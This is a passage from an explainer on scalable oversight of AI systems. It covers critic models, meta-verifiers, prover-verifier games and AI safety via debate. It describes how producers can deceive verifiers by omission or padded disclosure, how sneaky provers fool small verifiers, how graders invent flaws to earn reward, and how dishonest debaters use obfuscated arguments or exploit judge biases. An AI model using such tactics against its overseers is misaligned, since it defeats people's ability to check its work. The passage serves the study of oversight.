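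| Reader | Agreement with reference descriptions (0–100) | Prediction of the target's activity (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with prior training in converting the target's internal states into its own | 74.1 | 33.8 |

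Similarity to the target mattered more than size. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes such results to architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to convert them. The 70B model improved after it was trained to do this conversion, which fits the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting behaviour than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have shown that a model can pass standard tests of describing another model's internals without access to them.

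For oversight, this suggests using a copy of the producer, or a closely related model, as the reader. But Li and colleagues took their correct answers from existing interpretability methods, so their experiments can't show whether a reader would find a decisive fact that those methods miss.

### Paying only for new explanations

Saunders keeps the combined reward but lets the verifier learn from each explanation. The verifier scores an output before reading its explanation, using what it has learned from earlier explanations. It then rewards the explanation only if it adds something new.

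Suppose a new explanation adds 30 points. The first time the producer copies a story and explains how, it gets 75.5 + 30 = 105.5 points. If it repeats the trick, the verifier recognises it, gives the story −100 and adds no points for the explanation. Training treats each output as a separate episode, so the producer gains nothing by saving a trick for later. Explaining a trick never lowers the reward for the current output, and the producer eventually runs out of tricks that increase its reward.

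This works only if the explanations generalise. An explanation that names the copied book helps the verifier recognise copies of that book, but the library has ten million books, and the producer could collect the reward again with each one. It would be more useful to explain that the producer's activity log records which book it opened, because the verifier could then check the log for every later story.

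Saunders notes three weaknesses. The producer receives a high reward for each type of explanation only once, which makes explaining difficult to learn. The producer may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy long before it can explain that strategy, and the verifier will reward the deception until then. Finally, the scheme does not help with deceptions that have no general explanation. Another drawback is that the producer has to carry out each trick at least once, which may be acceptable for an unpublished story but not for an attack on a computer network.

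Saunders's other proposal, which combines rare checks with enormous penalties, also has a version with explanations. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, the producer may attach a report to its output. The verifier imposes the penalty only if it finds another explanation that makes the output look worse than the report did. This penalises the producer for leaving something out, but not for disclosing a fault.

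The verifier could look for the missing explanation by inspecting random places in a record of the producer's memory. It could also try random strings as explanations, but almost all of these would be gibberish, and a few might convince it that a good output was bad.

The penalties can also distort honest work, because a producer that hasn't read the whole library might copy something by accident. In Saunders's example, the producer chooses between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post. Accidental similarities are likely in an essay on Shakespeare because so many people have written about him, so the producer may choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable.

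### Explanations that leave things out or go on too long

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a story takes one line from a famous poem and its entire plot from a forgotten novel. If the producer discloses only the borrowed line, the verifier can confirm it in a minute and may then think the producer is being open.

The producer can also hide the similarity to the novel in a long list. Suppose it discloses forty similarities to other books, and only the one to the novel matters. If each takes three minutes to check, a verifier with thirty minutes can check ten. If it picks them at random, it has a 25% chance of checking the important one, and it has no time left to read the story. Rewarding the producer for the number of facts it discloses would encourage such lists. Limiting the length would prevent them, but would also give the producer an excuse for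 leaving things out.

Usable information is a better measure than a count because it depends on what the verifier can do with the explanation in thirty minutes. By that measure, a one-line note naming the novel scores higher than the list. But to reward usable information, a developer has to find out how much the explanation improved the verifier's judgment, which requires knowing the right judgment for at least some outputs.

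### Training a critic to find faults

A producer has a reason not to mention the faults in its own work. A separate critic that is rewarded for pointing out faults has no such reason, because it loses nothing when the output's score falls. However, the critic may report faults that do not exist.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Reviewers then looked for faults in summaries by the best model and by other people, some of whom had included a subtle error on purpose. Half of the reviewers also received up to eight critiques from the model.

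| | Without the model's critiques | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate errors found | 27% | 45% |
| Reviewers' critiques that the author of the misleading summary judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Reviewers found about 50% more faults in summaries when they had the model's critiques. The most convincing evidence comes from the summaries with deliberate errors, because the person who planted each error could say whether a reviewer had found it. In the other summaries, some of the extra faults might be bad critiques that reviewers accepted.

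The reviewers had the full text, so they could have found every fault without help. The text was short, so the task took at most about ten minutes, and the researchers had told them to read only as much as they needed. The critiques therefore saved the reviewers attention on a fairly easy task. Most of the additional faults were minor.

### When a model detects a fault but does not explain it

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether models could explain the faults they detected. A model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first was to take the answer the model rated as less likely to contain a fault. The second was to have the model criticise both answers and take the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model's ratings reflect information missing from its critiques.

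The ratings did better on summaries and 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of rules is satisfied, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed the same as the models got larger.

The 3-SAT result is striking because every wrong answer has a short witness. The critic needs to name only one broken rule, which a verifier can check by looking at three switches. Yet the models were better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at naming a broken rule. So the fourth premise of the argument for oversight schemes, that the fact has a form that takes little computation to check, can hold even when a model detects the problem but does not produce the witness.

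For summaries, the gap may have another cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries often contain faults. The model's low rating would then be justified on average, even though it had not noticed any particular fault.

### Critics for computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe each one, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

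Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made. On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up, so the bugs were derivable from what they had. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, and less to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

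The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much critiques help reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. But it shows that the critic can direct a verifier to answers worth checking again.

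Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage the critique commented on. They could not say which balance would produce the best training data. Reviewers who worked with the critic wrote more complete critiques than reviewers alone and included fewer invented problems than the critic alone.

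McAleese and colleagues used mostly short code samples. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, which may be harder to explain, or test whether catching more bugs leads to a better code-writing model.

The later paper *Critique-RL* (2025) more directly addresses how critiques affect the model that produces the answers. It trains a critic by having a second model revise its answers in response to the critiques, and aims to make the critiques both accurate and useful for revision.

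*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a critic can help a more capable producer. The weaker model solved 40% of the problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The stronger model solved 71.7% alone and 75% after revising its answers using the weaker model's critiques. The difference amounts to two of the sixty problems, so it could be due to chance. In a different comparison, the stronger model's success rate over sixteen attempts was slightly lower with the worst critiques than with none.

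### Checking the critiques

A critic can receive a full reward for a bad critique if the developer checks only its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader wrote an analysis of each proof and graded the proof 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 if it was complete. The closer the grade was to a human expert's, the higher the reward. The grader could therefore give a flawed proof the right grade, invent the flaw it described, and still receive the full reward.

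The researchers added a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws described in an analysis exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct grade with an invented reason received little reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier gave these ratings and was used in the training reward, the grader may have partly adapted to its particular standards.

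The grader had the entire proof, but checking a reported flaw is easier than searching for one. The researchers used this difference to label new proofs without human experts. They generated many analyses of each proof and ran several meta-verifications on every reported flaw. If these checks confirmed no flaws, the proof received a grade of 1. This method replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

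If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it. But if the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, repeating the analysis does not help.

Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Its reward resembles Christiano's sum:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

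The quality of the self-assessment is the product of two numbers, its agreement with the grader's verdict and the meta-verifier's rating. Since the reward is for accuracy rather than for the number of faults disclosed, the model can't earn more by adding faults to its proof. The outcome still depends on whether the grader finds the flaws. Suppose the model has written a proof with a fatal flaw that it has noticed, and receives full marks for everything else:

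| | The grader finds the flaw | The grader misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| The model presents the proof as complete | 0 | 1 |

The model gains 0.24 by admitting the flaw if the grader finds it, and loses 0.24 if the grader does not. On average, it therefore gains by admitting such flaws only if the grader finds them more than half the time. The scheme trains a model to recognise flaws that the grader can find, but penalises it for disclosing flaws the grader has missed, which is the case that the informed oversight problem is about.

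The training was still effective for mathematics. The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed to solve a competition problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

### Training solutions that a small verifier can check

Critics help with outputs that are hard to check, but a developer can also train the producer to write outputs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on school mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers. The answers improved, but the solutions became long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds for each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

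The researchers then trained the producer together with a small verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those the producer wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The producer learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do.

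The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which tricks to look for, and the helpful producer learns to write solutions that don't resemble them. Over several rounds, the sneaky producer needed more training to fool the verifier. This result is evidence of soundness only against the attacks the researchers tried.

People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a small model as verifier. The main study collected 15,983 human judgments. The producer solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only for correct answers solved about 80%, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

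The method worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the producer's training computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, possibly because the verifier was too weak to check the solutions. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky producer could then predict the verifier's mistakes more easily, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

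Both the small verifier and the human judges had the full problem and solution. Kirchner and colleagues stress that the producer's advantage was greater ability, not private information. Most adults could have worked through the arithmetic with more time, so the information the judges missed was hard to extract only because of the 45-second limit.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) leave the original producer unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. The original producer answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. A single producer trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee acknowledge that much of the difference may be because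 that producer had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Both methods train on problems with known answers, and developers would have to hope that a model trained this way also writes checkable solutions to problems whose answers are unknown. A checkable solution also need not reveal how the producer found it. This is a problem when the verifier needs to know whether a story was copied, since a copied story can be clear and still give no clue to its source. It doesn't matter in mathematics, where a proof is valid wherever it came from.

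## Debate before a judge with little time

A critic that is rewarded for finding faults may report faults that do not exist, and a verifier with little time may believe the critic. Debate addresses this by letting the producer reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each debater states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

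In the copied story example, an opponent could win by naming the book and page, but only if it knew which book the story came from. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal calculations. They expect this would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In an example from the same paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. Alice would have lost if she had switched her recommendation to Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient argument against Alaska.

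### Halving a dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose a computation starts with 1. Each step multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps only the last two digits, so the first values are 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 43. After 1,024 steps the correct value is 81, but Alice claims it is 43. The judge has time to do only one multiplication.

In each round, Alice states the value halfway through the disputed part. Bob then chooses the half where he thinks she made an error, and the next round covers only that half.

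| Round | Disputed part | Halfway point | Alice's value there | Correct value | Half that Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | 41 | 41 | Second |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | 83 | 61 | First |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | 1 | 1 | Second |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704 | 43 | 81 | First |
| 5 | 640 to 704 | 672 | 41 | 41 | Second |
| 6 | 672 to 704 | 688 | 61 | 61 | Second |
| 7 | 688 to 704 | 696 | 21 | 21 | Second |
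| 8 | 696 to 704 | 700 | 3 | 1 | First |
| 9 | 696 to 700 | 698 | 89 | 89 | Second |
| 10 | 698 to 700 | 699 | 67 | 67 | Second |

Only step 700 is left. Alice has said that the value is 67 before this step and 3 after it. The judge multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, and sees that the value should be 1.

Bob could have caught Alice even if she had given different values, because the disputed part always starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one. If her halfway value is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is correct, the second half does. Bob can therefore always choose a half with an error in it. If Alice is honest, every step is correct, so none of Bob's choices can lead to a wrong step.

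Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so a dispute over a billion steps takes 30. The judge's work hardly grows, but Bob has to know the correct values, which normally means doing the whole computation himself. (Here he could save himself the trouble, because the values repeat every 20 steps.)

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and Bob chooses the half whose count is false. They repeat this until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes about 100 rounds, but the debaters must know the counts.

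### What unlimited debaters can settle

A judge limited to polynomial time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If a producer may supply a witness, the judge can also confirm the "yes" answers of every problem in NP. If the producer, Alice, has an opponent, Bob, she has to find a statement that none of his replies can defeat, and each further round adds another layer of replies.

Irving and colleagues prove that debates with a polynomial number of rounds can settle every problem solvable in polynomial space. A computer can solve these problems with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, though it may need exponential time. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur who can't evaluate professional moves can still learn who wins by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

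Chen and colleagues note that this result still holds when the computation relies on human judgment, unlike the matching result for interactive proofs with one producer.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows the rules without error. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to settle all such problems. Whether training would produce honest debaters depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested for each setting. Training could also alternate between honesty and lying, because once both debaters become honest, they may forget how to refute lies, and one could then start lying again and win for a while.

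### How much of the transcript the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge has to read from the input and the debaters' messages. They represent the computation as a circuit whose gates each combine two bits into one, and use cross-examination instead of halving:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
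2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up that gate's value and its two inputs, and checks them.

If the circuit has s gates, Bob's number takes log₂ s bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. That is 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 23 for a million.

The debaters can do this with the judge's own work as well. They first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can settle any problem solvable in polynomial space by reading only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. The theorem also covers circuits designed separately for each input length. Conversely, any problem that a judge can settle by reading O(log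 n) bits belongs to this broader class.

For most problems of interest, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the input in bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so 2ᵏ must be greater than n. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

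Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But 20 is the lower limit, and their theorem allows a larger constant. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates, for example, the bound is about 43 queries. The judge still reads very little, although Alice's transcript may be enormous and Bob has to find the error in it.

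### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an argument can contain an error that neither can locate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither knew where it was. The paper called these obfuscated arguments.

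They explain the construction using formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even", and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If the digit is even, the second claim is false. If the digit is odd, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob doesn't know which to attack.

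Alice can then split both claims again. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these new claims is false, and if A is true, both are true. She can split the other original claim in the same way, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

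A judge would notice that a digit of π is irrelevant to a physics problem. So in practice, the dishonest debater picks statements that sound like steps in an honest argument and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

The factoring example, slightly adapted from Barnes and Christiano, shows why Bob may be unable to help. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 2,048-bit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test and learns that it is not, but the test doesn't give him the factors. Alice argues that the number has no prime factor up to some number X, and none between X and the number's square root. She chooses X so that both claims look equally likely. If Bob could always tell which claim was false, he could find the smaller factor in about a thousand rounds of halving, and so factor the number efficiently.

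Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics arguments because they saw no comparable way to distinguish those arguments from honest ones.

Halving no longer helps when an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and each step is so hard to check that neither debater can locate the flaw. Bob can only guess which half is false. Checking one random step finds the flaw one time in a thousand, and the judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. The flaw's location can be derived, but that takes more computation than either the judge or the honest debater can do, so the honest debater can't tell the judge where the flaw is.

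If the judge rejected every argument in which Bob says there is a flaw he can't find, a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct argument by saying the same. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell a correct argument from a flawed one, because almost every step in the flawed one is correct too. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in physics could also be long and depend on many steps. Two that they had only partly worked out already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide correctly.

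A reader suggested the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. Elizabeth Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought the debater's reasons might be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach will get messy without being able to prove this to a layperson one step at a time.

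### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader suggested that both debaters should write out their complete arguments in terms the judge can understand, and then quote each other's weak points. This works if the argument is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a precise version, in which both the honest debater and the judge have limited computing power:

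1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
2. Bob checks the steps and points to one that he considers wrong, along with the earlier values it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step, asking at most a fixed number of questions of human judgment.

For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time at most proportional to T log T. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a question, and the number of questions doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the other has unlimited computing power. Bob can find a flaw in 1,000 steps here because each step is simple enough for him to check and he has time to check them all.

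People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for uncertain judgments. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate. If he doesn't, the two debaters jointly generate a random number to decide the judgment, so neither can choose the outcome.

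This version requires that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a large error in the result. If every estimate is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgments the judge needs is proportional to K², so the protocol saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

A fixed number of judgments can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a judge would need about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment for K = 1. Those constants serve the proof and aren't recommended for practice, but the theorem alone does not show that the amount of human work would be feasible.

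The main restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when there is a short argument that an AI system could check, and gives this as the reason for wanting protocols that explore only part of the full argument. For a large piece of software, Alice might have to document how and why every part works, even if the judge only needs to know whether one function returns the right value.

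### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the debaters explore only in part, but no longer require Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, called the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
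4. The debate continues with that claim until the judge can settle it directly.

In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates are compatible with a false conclusion, because the flaw could be in any step. Alice has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but she can't, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

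But suppose Alice's argument has the same form and no flaw. Bob can again give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. The true figure is 100%, but the difference is too small for the judge to notice, so Alice loses even though she is right.

The protocol therefore works only for honest arguments that are stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot change the conclusion much. A correct answer that has only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who has a stable argument, and can solve the smaller problems in it, wins against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who wins on average, using not much more computation than the prover. This second guarantee holds even when the arguments are unstable.

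It is reasonable to require stability when people judge the individual claims, because their judgments are imprecise. In software, this requirement favours a programmer who supplies many overlapping tests. The judge may doubt that any one test is good evidence, but the tests together can still make it likely that the program works.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of a claim given the answers to other claims. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim by itself, which can be very different. For example, if Bob is certain that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false, each step is 99.9% likely to be true by itself, but if the other 999 are true, the remaining step is certainly false.

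The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, so some false answers could still win. And the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which works only once the prover's strategy is fixed, but both strategies change during training.

### Choosing claims by how much depends on them

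*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers on some question are correct and support her view, and says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking one of the 66 at random.

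If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single false claim is enough to reverse the result, and a random pick may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
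3. Otherwise Bob chooses one claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that claim.

After d rounds, the judge settles the last claim directly.

The measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Each claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example with 66 papers, every such set includes at least 17 of them, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob chooses each claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

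| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's guaranteed chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 1,000 steps are correct | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. With a limit ρ of 4 and d = 3 rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of catching her to at least 95%. The full tree of claims, with 99 at each branch, would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the judge takes ten minutes to settle each final claim, 191 debates would take about 32 hours and the full tree would take more than 18 years.

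The saving shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and ten rounds, Alice might be caught only once in about a million debates. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly when she is honest, and to find an argument whose sensitivity stays below the limit in every round.

Unlike the prover-estimator protocol, the new one gives a guarantee for every individual question. An honest strategy also works whatever the other debater does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable but have not tested it.

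They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment and not inspect how it works. Suppose every branch of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

queries, even if they can see the entire argument. For the argument with 1,000 steps, d is 1 and ρ is 1,000, so being right 95% of the time takes at least 900 queries. A cleverer choice of questions cannot reduce the number below this.

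The result counts both Bob's predictions of what people would say and the judge's questions to actual people, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob checks all 1,000 steps and the judge checks one. Similarly, a contract that is acceptable only if all 1,000 clauses are fair has a sensitivity of 1,000. The new protocol would normally reject the argument that it is acceptable, but an opponent who can read every clause can still show the judge an unfair one. Debate is harder when the conclusion depends on every step and there are too many steps for either debater to check.

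The robust computations that one producer can prove to a verifier are a special case of computations with low sensitivity. If at least 5% of the answers must change to reverse the result, the sensitivity is at most 20. Debate allows more flexible arguments because Alice can decide how to break up each claim as the debate proceeds.

### Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Early experiments on debate mostly gave the debaters information that the judge did not have. Irving and colleagues chose this design because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so the researchers could not test debaters whose only advantage over the judge was better reasoning.

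In one experiment, two programs had access to an image of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The programs took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify, and the judge chose the digit that fitted the revealed pixels better.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after a debate, liar free to change the answer | Accuracy after a debate, liar committed to one answer |
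|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar choose one false answer in advance helped a great deal. The debaters could try out thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so the experiment came close to testing perfect play. But the judge had no access to the hidden pixels. The experiment shows that competing debaters can select useful evidence for a judge who is missing most of it.

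Later experiments used language models and longer texts. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, and they could quote from the story to support their answers. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%, respectively. The experiment again tested how well debate conveys information that the judge does not have.

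### Experiments in which the judge sees everything

To test whether debate helps a judge get information that is hard to extract from an output, the judge must see the same material as the debaters but be worse at working out what follows from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared this design with one in which only the debaters see a text. When the text was hidden from them, weak judges did better with debate than when answering alone. When the judges had the same material as the debaters, on tasks such as mathematics and logic, the results were mixed. Success with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence that debate will help a judge who has the whole output but little time.

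Barnes and Christiano's physics debates belong to the second kind. The judges saw the complete problem but knew less physics than the debaters. To find judges who reasoned well but knew little physics, the researchers accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Their earlier judges, recruited online without this screening, had often been inattentive or reasoned poorly.

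In these debates, dishonest debaters could mislead the judge by avoiding precise answers, making true statements that were misleading together, or using an ambiguous phrase and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers found rules to counter each tactic. For example, after an ambiguous statement, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate took the copy's place. None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

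A related method has worked at large scale in mathematics. Li and colleagues describe the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a grader and a meta-verifier, as similar to debate. The grader and meta-verifier both had the complete proof, but the proof's author did not reply to the criticism, so the training did not test the full back-and-forth of a debate.

*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, reports that training on debates made the proposed answers more accurate but was accompanied by exploitation of the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concludes that biases in judgment undermine the method. Its instructions fix the evidence, the claim to be answered and the conclusion, and vary only how the debaters connect them, so that the effect of persuasive reasoning can be separated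 from the effect of the facts.

Such biases can do more damage in a debate than in a random check. If a judge makes mistakes on only one step in a thousand, those mistakes would rarely matter when checking a step at random. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can build an argument whose only false step is one the judge will accept. An honest opponent can point the judge to that exact step and still lose. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if they share the same bias.
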